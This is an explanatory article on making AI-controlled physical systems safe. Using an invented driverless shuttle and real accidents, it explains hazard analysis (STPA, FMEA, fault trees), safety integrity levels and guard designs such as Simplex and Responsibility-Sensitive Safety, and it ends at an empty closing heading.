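# Trustworthy interfaces between AI software and physical systems in safety-critical industries

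## What connects AI software to a physical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can kill or injure people. Examples include aircraft, trains, power grids, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers have become very good at building some of these. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US National Academies committee. Engineers achieved safety levels like this largely by understanding what each part of the machine did and why.

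Machine-learning models are hard to understand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a model's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can read the resulting numbers the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. These models now steer vehicles, guide surgical instruments and make recommendations to power grid operators.

AI software can cause physical injury only through an interface, which is everything between the software and the physical process, in both directions. The interface includes the sensors, the conversion of their readings into data, the path that commands take, any guard (a simpler component that can block or replace a command), the actuators such as brakes and valves, and the displays that operators watch.

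### Once around the loop

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a control loop for engineers who look for hazards. A controller acts on a process, and feedback from the process shows the effect. Thomas (2018) adds a process model, which matters a great deal for AI. The controller chooses its actions using this internal picture of the process, which feedback keeps up to date. If the picture is wrong, even a good decision rule produces a bad command.

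An imaginary driverless shuttle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s², and has a total delay of 0.5 s between something appearing on the road and the brakes taking hold. When a person steps out, the camera converts light into pixels, and a neural network uses the pixels to estimate that a pedestrian is 20 m ahead. Planning software determines that the shuttle should stop and sends a number to the brake controller. The brakes slow the shuttle, which changes the next camera image. The shuttle covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m during the delay and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it stops after 15 m, 5 m short of the person.

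Each step in that chain is a translation, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that every boundary can lose or alter uncertainty, meaning and assumptions about behaviour. As a simple example, suppose the invented shuttle's speed sensor sends "10", meaning metres per second, but the planner reads it as kilometres per hour. The planner then calculates with a speed of 2.8 m/s and a stopping distance of about 2.2 m, even though the number was transmitted correctly and every part is working.

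An interface can also lose timing information. If a busy processor increases the delay from 0.5 s to 1 s, the stopping distance grows from 15 m to 20 m, but a planner that receives positions without time stamps cannot detect the change. Interfaces often drop uncertainty first. A network may rate a dark shape as 55% shadow and 45% pedestrian, but an interface that forwards only the most likely label sends "shadow", just as it would if the network had rated the shape as 99% shadow.

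Lost meaning is harder to spot because the data look fine. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered touchdown. The sensors also produced a signal when the legs unfolded. The software requirements omitted this known behaviour, so in their account the software treated the signal as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 m above the surface. Commands can also change meaning on their way to the physical system. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown in a crosswind did not trigger the weight-on-wheels switches, so the thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking, stayed locked. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high power to stop sooner. Instead, the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. Neither case involved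 AI, but learned components add to the same problem.

As part of a research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose that the interface specify more than the data format. It should also specify the vocabulary of objects, the coordinate system, the units, how long an estimate holds, its uncertainty and the evidence behind it, and it should let a component output "unknown". But people can only write down what they know or suspect, so a written contract would have saved the Polar Lander only if someone had thought to include the leg signal.

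### Why an accuracy score does not settle the matter

Developers usually describe a perception model by its accuracy on a benchmark. The best result the National Academies committee cited on ImageNet, a test in which a model names the object in a photograph, was 97.0% accuracy. The committee compared this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion, and concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

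That conclusion seems right, but the comparison is inexact because an image score counts errors per photograph, while safety targets count dangerous failures per hour or per occasion. If the invented shuttle's network classified ten images a second with 3% errors, it would make over a thousand mistakes an hour. The score also doesn't distinguish brief mistakes from persistent ones. Most might do no harm, since the next image would correct them a tenth of a second later, but a single mistake that persisted for three seconds could kill someone.

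On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that combined cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists how the car's software classified her. Radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. Lidar then labelled her "other", then a vehicle, and switched between the two for about a second before changing to bicycle, unknown, and bicycle again with 1.2 seconds left. As the labels changed, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her. The car had detected her in some form for several seconds, ample time to stop, but it had no continuous history of one object moving across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensors particularly poor and note that better ones have replaced it, but they add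 that nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

A score also depends on the pictures in the test. The National Academies committee warns against trusting a learned model on inputs its training data doesn't cover, and it is hard to determine with existing methods whether a new input is covered. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data used to train and test it.

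A learned component with a modest score can still be part of a safe system. The committee describes the safety engineer's task as designing a system that meets the required failure rate even though its learned components cannot.

### Harm, hazard, risk and the grades of safety

Safety engineers use ordinary words in narrow senses. Many of these senses come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions. Ladkin (2008) explains and criticizes its definitions in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health. The standard defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which Ladkin finds close to useless. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives a more useful definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under a particular set of worst-case conditions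 in the surroundings. The invented shuttle is in a hazardous state when it drives at 10 m/s with an obstacle 12 m ahead. Harm follows if the obstacle is a person who fails to jump clear. The designer can do something about the hazardous state but has very little influence over whether the person gets out of the way.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it has to be calculated separately for each harm. Ladkin gives the example of riding his bicycle, where he is certain to scratch himself eventually and has a small chance of being killed by a car. Combining the certainty of some harm with the severity of a scratch would make cycling seem about as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death would make cycling seem as risky as jumping off a building.

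Tolerable risk is the risk that a society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk stays below that level. This level can't be calculated. Ladkin points out that if people's willingness to drive proves acceptance, then German roads, with more than 5,000 deaths a year when he wrote, were safe by definition. People may also judge the same death differently when a machine causes it. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenth of Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them.

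Once a tolerable risk has been chosen, engineers divide it among the parts of the system. For this, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The standard measures them in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. According to Electropedia, the online dictionary of the standards body IEC, a function in low-demand mode has to act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as technicians test it. Anything more frequent is high-demand or continuous mode. The limits below follow the standard's tables as reproduced in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*.

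| Level | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure each time the function must act | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

All such figures hold only inside an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work, such as certain streets, weather, speeds or patient groups. The National Academies committee uses "operational domain" more narrowly, for the conditions that the training data cover. If a regulator approved the invented shuttle for rain but its training images contained hardly any, rain would be inside the shuttle's operating domain but outside its operational domain in the committee's sense.

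IEC 61508 and related standards developed around faults, such as a failed sensor, a broken wire or a software bug. A newer standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers the hazards that remain when everything works as intended but the situation exceeds what the design can handle. This is called functional insufficiency, and the Polar Lander and Tupolev cases both resemble it. Learned components blur the distinction somewhat. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun has not broken, so ISO 21448 fits the case. Bloomfield and Rushby, who define failure as any departure from specified or expected behaviour, would count it as a component failure. The choice of term matters in practice because replacing a part fixes a fault but not an insufficiency, since spare copies of the same network would miss the same pedestrian.

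### Where trust should rest

People who agree on this vocabulary still disagree about what to rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby name two positions. The "trustworthiness" perspective seeks confidence in the AI itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. The National Academies committee comes close to this position when it finds that developers must redesign learned components to keep verified levels of accuracy throughout their operational domain. The committee wants components that report their uncertainty for each input, recognise inputs beyond their competence and withstand a known range of disturbances. This is attractive because if a model is reliably right whenever it reports low uncertainty, the rest of the system can use that report to determine when caution is needed. But the committee also expects that learned components will never be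 perfect, and it wants system designs to allow for that.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour the "dependability" perspective. They argue that when a system must fail only extremely rarely, testing alone cannot give enough confidence, and engineers must also understand how the critical parts work. They consider such understanding infeasible at present for learned components, so they think the designer should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler safeguards that conventional methods can assure. They complain that work from the other perspective often fails to assess realistically what harm is possible and how confident engineers must be that it will be prevented.

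They acknowledge a weakness in their own position. A safeguard for a self-driving car has to know where the other road users are, and detecting them is the task that required AI in the first place. If that information is wrong, the safeguard can't reliably tell whether a command is safe. They therefore treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, along which designers rely more or less on the quality of the AI to argue that the system is safe. Changing the task can sometimes avoid the problem. They observe that a shuttle bus on its own isolated track, for example, no longer needs sophisticated AI perception.

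In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) extend the dependability argument. They distinguish "safe AI", which itself meets the standard for safety-critical software, from "safe use of AI", in which the system stays safe whatever the AI does. They think pursuing safe AI wastes much of the technology's value, because every rule that makes an AI easier to assure also limits what it can do. In their example, a car uses AI for smooth adaptive cruise control, while radar or lidar with simple rule-based logic prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the collision function intervenes and the passengers get an uncomfortable ride. The AI's erratic behavior is then a reliability problem, which needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem.

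This works well where simple instruments can measure the dangerous states, as in the reactor trip systems that Winther and Fredriksen cite, but it is less convincing on a public street. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one kind of road accident (a US study of 5.9 million crashes sorted them into 37 categories) and that emergency braking is a crude response to many of them. A chemical plant can probably sit near the dependability end of the spectrum, but the makers of a robotaxi for city traffic have to rely partly on its perception in their safety argument and must provide evidence to justify that reliance.

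### A risk budget for the invented shuttle

Both camps need to know how good a safeguard has to be. Calculating this for the invented shuttle requires the two remaining figures. Its AI gives a dangerous command, one that creates a hazard, once per 1,000 km, and its operator will tolerate at most one severe collision per 10 million km. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not recommendations.

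Over 10 million km, the AI gives 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000 dangerous commands. Each is a demand, meaning the guard must act to prevent harm. On the pessimistic assumption that every dangerous command the guard misses causes a severe collision, and with one collision allowable, the guard may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, in which the automation company Omron reproduces IEC text, gives the same relation: the rate of hazardous events equals the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. For the shuttle, one dangerous command per 1,000 km multiplied by one failure per 10,000 demands gives one collision per 10 million km.

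At 36 km/h the shuttle covers 1,000 km in about 28 hours, so the guard must act far more than once a year and the right-hand column of the table applies. Ten million kilometres take about 278,000 hours. One dangerous failure in that time is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the band for SIL 1. Looking up "1 in 10,000" in the middle column would wrongly place the guard on the border of SIL 3 and SIL 4.

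The budget is also tighter than it looks, because it gives the whole allowance to missed commands and leaves nothing for failed brakes or for a guard that stops the shuttle abruptly in front of a lorry. And it is based on the AI's average rate of dangerous commands. If snow raises that rate to one per 100 km, the guard must fail no more than once in 100,000 demands while the snow lasts.

Above all, the IEC text warns that the multiplication holds only if the guard is adequately independent of the controller. Suppose dirt on a camera causes one in every hundred dangerous commands, and the guard relies on the same camera. The guard would miss those commands however well the rest of it was built, resulting in 100 severe collisions over 10 million km, against a limit of one.

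## Finding out how the interface can cause harm

The dirty camera invalidated the shuttle's risk budget because the AI and its guard both relied on it, a dependence that was not visible in the arithmetic. Engineers have to search for causes like this, preferably before they build anything. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a way to do this for systems that contain a lot of software. It treats accidents as control problems. The analyst starts from commands that could be dangerous, rather than parts that might break, and works back to why the system might give them. The method has four steps.

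### Step 1: losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Two are enough for the invented shuttle: someone dies or is injured (L1), or the shuttle or other property is damaged (L2). The analyst then lists the hazards, describing each as a state of the shuttle as a whole:

- H1: The shuttle is closer to a person or object in its path than its stopping distance, which is 15 m at full speed (L1, L2).
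- H2: The shuttle slows so sharply that passengers fall or the vehicle behind cannot stop (L1, L2).
- H3: The shuttle moves while its doors are open (L1).

"Brake failure" is one of many causes of H1, so it doesn't belong here. An analyst who writes it down at this stage may overlook the other causes. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe", because a statement like "the shuttle drives unsafely" doesn't specify a condition to check.

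The analyst turns a hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, such as "the shuttle must keep its stopping distance clear", then adds another constraint for when the first is broken. For example, if a person steps out 12 m ahead, the shuttle can't stop in time, but full braking over the last 7 m cuts the impact speed from 10 m/s to about 5.5 m/s.

### Step 2: the control structure

Next the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. In the shuttle, a supervisor in a control room can order the planning software to stop, the planner commands the brake controller, and the brake controller operates the brakes. Arrows pointing down the page show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. An arrow means only that the design provides for a message, not that the message arrives or that the receiver acts on it.

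The drawing also helps to work out what feedback each controller needs. In an aircraft example from Leveson and Thomas, a brake control unit has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skids. The shuttle's planner has to start braking while the stopping distance is still clear. To do that, it needs the shuttle's speed, the distance to the person, the time at which the camera took the picture, and the grip of the tyres on the road.

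Before examining any commands, the analyst has found a serious flaw. The design so far has no feedback about grip, and the planner's calculations use a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² in all weather. If wet leaves halve that figure, braking takes 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 20 m and the shuttle needs 25 m to stop.

### Step 3: dangerous commands

A command can be missing, wrongly given, mistimed, or held for the wrong length of time. The table gives hypothetical examples of these four problems for three machines.

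| Type | Shuttle: apply the brakes | Insulin pump: deliver insulin | Grid breaker: disconnect a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The shuttle doesn't brake for a person 20 m ahead | The pump gives no insulin while blood sugar is high and rising | The breaker leaves a short-circuited line connected |
| Wrongly given | The shuttle brakes fully on a clear road with a lorry close behind | The pump gives insulin when blood sugar is already low | The breaker disconnects a healthy line while neighbouring lines are at their limit |
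| Mistimed | The brakes take hold more than 1 s after a person appears 20 m ahead | The pump gives a mealtime dose hours late, when blood sugar is falling | The breaker disconnects a faulty line only after generators have fallen out of step |
| Wrong duration | The shuttle releases the brakes after 1 s, while still moving at 5 m/s | The pump keeps delivering after blood sugar has fallen too low | The breaker holds a line disconnected too briefly, and it goes live while a crew is repairing it |

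"Wrongly given" includes the right command in the wrong amount or direction, such as gentle braking when the shuttle needs full braking. Duration matters only for commands that last. If a breaker has separate "open" and "close" commands, the danger to the repair crew is a "close" command that comes too early, so that danger goes on the list either way.

Every entry needs a context, because designers would never have included a command that was always dangerous. A full entry for the shuttle is "The planner does not command braking while a person is 20 m ahead in the shuttle's path (H1)." The context has to describe the actual conditions on the road. "The planner does not brake because the network reports a clear road" gives one cause of the failure to brake, and causes belong in the next step.

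The analyst also has to keep the entry even if a guard would catch the mistake. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because safeguards can fail too. This matters a good deal for AI, where it is tempting to rely on the guard and stop analysing.

### Step 4: causal scenarios, and the requirements that follow

The analyst now asks why the controller might give each dangerous command, and why a correct command might have no effect. A controller can go wrong because it breaks down, its decision rule is bad, another controller sends it a dangerous instruction, or its picture of the process is wrong. In the last case, the analyst has to trace the information behind that picture back to its source. For a human controller such as the supervisor, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the causes as missing, late or unclear feedback; a mistaken idea of how the system behaves;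 and errors in procedures or instructions.

Four scenarios for the shuttle:

- In low sun, the interface reduces the network's 55% shadow and 45% pedestrian to "shadow", as described earlier, and the planner treats the road as clear.
- A busy processor doubles the delay, which the planner can't detect without time stamps, and the shuttle uses up the whole 20 m.
- The planner commands full braking in time, but wet leaves stretch the stopping distance to 25 m.
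- The wheels lock on ice, and the wheel sensors correctly report zero speed. The planner treats the shuttle as stationary and releases the brakes while it is still sliding.

Each scenario describes how one event leads to the next. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list only the factors ("sensor failure, late data, loss of power"), which hides how they combine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed form for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

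The scenarios lead to written requirements:

1. The perception software must send the planner the probability of every label for each object in the shuttle's path. The planner must brake unless the probability of a person is below a set limit.
2. Every position must carry the time at which the camera took the picture. If the total delay exceeds 0.5 s, the planner must lower the speed until the shuttle can again stop within 15 m. For a delay of 1 s, that means at most 8.2 m/s.
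3. The planner must compare the braking it commands with the braking it gets, and lower its top speed on slippery roads. At 2.5 m/s² the limit is 7.5 m/s, because 7.5 × 0.5 + 7.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 15 m.
4. The planner must hold the brakes until a sensor that doesn't rely on the wheels confirms that the shuttle has stopped.

Requirement 1 leads to hazard H2, because a shuttle that brakes for every doubtful shadow will often stop hard on an empty road. The team therefore has to repeat step 3 for each new requirement. Here, the team might decide that the shuttle should slow gently for doubtful shapes while they are still far away.

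### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing how each part can fail and what would follow, then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, which only ranks the failures and is not a probability. On a scale of 1 to 5, a blank camera image might score 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 and a blurred one 5 × 3 × 4 = 60, so the team would deal with blur first.

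A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as "the brakes lose pressure", and traces its causes, using AND where causes must occur together and OR where any one is enough. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Suppose the shuttle has two brake pumps, either of which can maintain pressure alone, and each fails on one trip in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one trip in a million, a kind of estimate that STPA doesn't produce. A leak in their shared fluid line would disable the brakes by itself. The analyst looks for the smallest sets of events that can cause the unwanted one, and a set with only one event, like the leak, is a weak point.

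Both methods are poor at finding hazards that arise when no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as his test plan required. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile from a better position, as its designers had intended. An FMEA would have rows for a missile that doesn't launch, but probably none for software that works as designed. A fault tree could include the swap only if the analyst had already thought of it.

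An analyst can enter "misses a pedestrian" in an FMEA as a failure of the learned component, but that row wouldn't show that the interface had discarded the 45% estimate that could have saved the person.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, so they are not neutral. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested the methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. They had two hours of training per method and two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

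| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 min |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 min |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 min |

STPA came out ahead, but by less than the table suggests. The shares in the first column add up to exactly 100%, so the researchers apparently combined the lists without removing duplicates. If so, each share shows how much of the combined list came from that method, not how complete that method's list was. The students got 36% more requirements from STPA than from FMEA but took 23% longer, so they found about 10% more per hour. They averaged 116 minutes on STPA in a 120-minute session, so some may have run out of time.

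The students using STPA also missed 30% of the requirement types that the methods together found, which is evidence against the claim that STPA finds everything the others do. Nine sessions with beginners aren't enough to settle this, and a count of requirements doesn't show which ones are important. Still, the result is a good reason to use more than one method. A guide from the German car industry's association (VDA, 2025) covers all three. For the shuttle, STPA suits the communication between network, planner and brakes, while FMEA and fault trees suit the pumps and valves.

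### Causes peculiar to learned components

An STPA scenario stops too early if it ends with "the network reported a clear road," because the cause of such an error usually lies in the network's training. *UniSTPA* (2025), a proposal for extending STPA to self-driving cars, makes this criticism of current practice, saying that analysts mostly apply the method to the system in operation, leave out data collection and training, and treat the model as a black box.

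A list of known weaknesses helps fill the gap. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) work through such a list to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train. They define a concern as an underlying issue specific to AI that may harm safety. The table applies several of their concerns to the shuttle and adds overconfidence, in which a network assigns its outputs higher probabilities than its record justifies.

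| Concern | How the shuttle could miss a person | A requirement that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The training images contain hardly any wheelchair users | The data contain an agreed number of images of each kind of road user in each kind of weather |
| Inaccurate labels | The people who labelled the images skipped anyone half hidden by a parked car | A second person has checked an agreed share of the labels |
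| Synthetic data | The network learned from simulated rain that doesn't look like real rain | Scores on real and simulated rain differ by less than an agreed amount |
| Distribution shift | The town changes its street lamps after training | Scores on fresh recordings stay above an agreed limit |
| Overconfidence | The network rates real people as almost certainly shadows | Among shapes that the network rates as "not a person", the share of actual people stays below an agreed limit |
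| Missing specification | Nobody decided whether a person lying in the road counts as a pedestrian | Independent reviewers have approved a written definition that covers such cases |

Gaps in the specification often affect the network through its training labels. For the train's track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues note that one person might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track bed. If nobody has written down which is right, the network learns a mixture. They worry more about systematic errors like this than about random ones, since networks can learn well despite some random labelling mistakes.

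Synthetic data are hard to avoid, because real pictures of accidents are rare. The gap between simulated and real pictures is a form of distribution shift. Schnitzer and colleagues compare both the network's scores and its internal activity on real and synthetic pictures, because equal scores alone depend heavily on which pictures the team chose. A large difference in activity is a reason to doubt the synthetic data.

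### Turning a concern into a requirement

"The network must be robust" can't be tested. Schnitzer and colleagues break a concern into narrower goals until each one leads to a requirement with a yes-or-no answer. For the track detector they divide robustness into three parts:

- **Deliberate attacks.** The project's risk analysis rated tailor-made attacks on the images as negligibly likely, so the requirement is a written argument for leaving them out, which safety, AI and railway experts must approve. An assessor might well want to challenge that argument.
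- **Known conditions.** These include sensor noise, bad light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather and partly hidden track. The team builds a test set for each condition, and the detector's score on each must reach a threshold fixed beforehand.
- **Unknown conditions.** The team has to search for further weaknesses and test the detector on what it finds.

The score is intersection over union, which is the number of pixels labelled as track in both the detector's output and the correct answer, divided by the number labelled as track in either. If the track fills 100,000 pixels and the detector misses only the farthest 500, it scores 99.5%, even though that stretch may be the one that matters for braking. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that thresholds for one component can create false confidence about the whole system. They leave the threshold values for a team of experts to set.

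For the invented shuttle, the values can come from the risk budget, which allows the AI one dangerous command per 1,000 km. Suppose a doubtful shape appears in the shuttle's path every 100 m, or 10,000 times in 1,000 km, and the network rates every one as "not a person". The overconfidence requirement must then be that at most one of those 10,000 ratings is wrong. A limit of 1% would allow up to 100 missed people per 1,000 km. Checking the requirement will take tens of thousands of test cases.

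### Recognising a poor analysis

An assessor can test the analysis by tracing one requirement back to a loss and one dangerous command forward to a requirement. If either trace fails, the analysts probably filled in the tables separately. The assessor can also check the wording. For example, "The planner brakes unsafely, causing a collision" gives an outcome instead of the context that makes braking unsafe, so nobody can turn it into a rule for the planner. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and they want reviewers to check every box marked "not applicable". In an analysis of an AI system, the assessor should also look for scenarios that end at "the network made an error" and for dangerous commands that the team dropped because a guard exists.

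A very long analysis isn't necessarily a good one. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that analysts check each command against four types of danger and each dangerous command against four types of scenario. A machine with 20 commands therefore has 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 combinations to consider, even if each type of danger arises in only one context. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports up to a few thousand requirements for systems such as self-driving vehicles and helicopter operations, and a lack of methods for ranking them. An assessor should ask how the team decided which requirements to address first.

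No analysis can show that its list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas say their types of dangerous command are provably complete, but that covers only the ways a listed command can go wrong. People still choose the losses, draw the control structure and imagine the contexts, and they can always miss something that happens on a street, such as a person carrying a large mirror across the road. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it is hard to claim completeness for their list of operating conditions, so they also search for unknown ones.

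The team can record how it searched for hazards, have other people repeat the search, and update the list with what it learns in operation. It can also limit what the AI can do. For example, a guard that measures the distance ahead can stop the shuttle even when the AI fails for a reason nobody listed.

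## Limiting what the AI can make the machine do

The strictest limit is to give the AI no control over the machine. The AI offers advice, a person decides, and the AI has no connection to the actuators. Engineers have to show that no such connection exists, even an indirect one such as a maintenance login that the AI's computer shares with the brake controller. They also have the much harder task of showing that the person has enough time and knowledge to reject bad advice.

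When the AI only advises, a person has to approve each action, which takes time. That delay is acceptable for a grid operator with ten minutes to choose between two plans, but not for a driverless shuttle that needs to stop. If the supervisor of the hypothetical shuttle had to approve every stop and took 1.5 s to react, the total delay would grow from 0.5 s to 2 s and the stopping distance from 15 m to 30 m.

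### Fixed limits and interlocks

Fixed limits can still constrain an AI that has to act too quickly for a person to approve each action. A speed limiter in the shuttle's motor controller caps the speed at 10 m/s, whatever the planner requests. An interlock blocks one particular dangerous combination of conditions. For example, a switch in the door frame that cuts power to the motor while the door is open prevents the planner from driving off, although the shuttle could still roll down a hill.

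Here, engineers have to prove that the switch, the limiter and the wiring work, that the AI's software can't change or bypass them, and that the limit is right, but they don't have to prove anything about the AI.

A fixed limit has to suit the worst conditions in which it applies. On wet leaves, the shuttle can stop within 15 m only at 7.5 m/s or less. A limiter that can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones would have to enforce 7.5 m/s all year, so every kilometre would take 133 s instead of 100 s. A fixed limit also doesn't help when the right command depends on the situation. It would still allow 5 m/s, which is fine on an empty street but dangerous with a person 3 m ahead.

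The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the standard warning against treating hardware interlocks as redundant when software seems to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died of their injuries. The machine contained no AI. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the target in place. On the earlier Therac-20, independent hardware circuits blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The designers of the Therac-25 left out many of these protections and relied on software for the checks.

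At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, operators twice selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The speed of the correction triggered a timing bug, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in its path. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. The Therac-20's software turned out to have a similar bug, but its hardware circuits stopped the beam, so the bug did nothing worse than blow fuses. Those blown fuses were also a record of how often the interlock had to stop a software error. A team planning to replace an old controller with AI should collect that kind of record before removing anything.

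### A guard with a fallback

The standard design for a guard that takes the situation into account is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It runs two controllers side by side. One, such as a neural network, performs well but is too complex to verify. The other, the fallback, is simple, conservative and thoroughly verified.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains when a guard should switch from the main controller to its fallback. Designers first define the system's safe states, then identify a smaller set within them, the recovery region, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The guard switches to the fallback at the edge of this region. The paper's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

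In other words, the AI keeps control only while the fallback could still keep the system safe from every state that the system could reach before the next check. For the shuttle, with full braking as the fallback, the guard can calculate a margin:

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the total delay and b the braking deceleration. The margin h is the distance left once the shuttle has stopped. The table gives the margin at 10 m/s with a person standing 20 m ahead.

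| Conditions | Distance needed to stop | Margin h |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (τ = 0.5 s, b = 5 m/s²) | 15 m | 5 m |
| Delay doubles to 1 s | 20 m | 0 m |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 25 m | −5 m |

At each check, the margin h must be large enough to stay positive until the next one, because the AI stays in charge in between. If the guard checks ten times a second, the shuttle covers up to 1 m between checks, so the guard must brake whenever h is below 1 m, or when anything is closer than 16 m. Without the speed limiter, a planner that accelerated at 2 m/s² could use up another half metre. With a sensor that scans only twice a second, the guard would have to brake for anything within 20 m.

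The guard also needs the right values for the delay and the grip. The designer can make the guard measure them, which adds parts that need proof, or can assume the worst of both. Under the worst-case assumption, the shuttle needs 30 m to stop and will brake for many harmless things. The person might also move. Someone walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in the 2.5 s it takes to stop.

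Engineers have to prove that the fallback works from every state in the recovery region, that the guard never allows a command that would take the system out of that region, and that the guard's inputs are correct. The design's main advantage is that they don't have to prove anything about the AI. However, it reduces performance, because the guard blocks everything outside the recovery region, including manoeuvres that a skilled controller could complete safely.

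Traffic makes the calculation harder because other vehicles move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum gap to a vehicle ahead in the same lane is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

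where ρ is the response time, a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can count on afterwards, v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front, and b_f is the hardest that vehicle might brake. If the sum is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

For the shuttle, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the gap to a parked car is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m. This is more than 15 m because the formula allows for the planner speeding up until the moment it brakes. If the car in front is also moving at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it will travel at least another 6.25 m before it stops, and the required gap drops to 11.1 m.

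The proof works by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake after the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen in that period, and afterwards the same argument applies. The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than b_f. Setting b_f to infinity would remove that risk, but the rear car would then have to treat a moving car ahead as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to settle such values. The rules ensure only that the car doesn't cause a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if its neighbours swerve into it.

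### When stopping is itself dangerous

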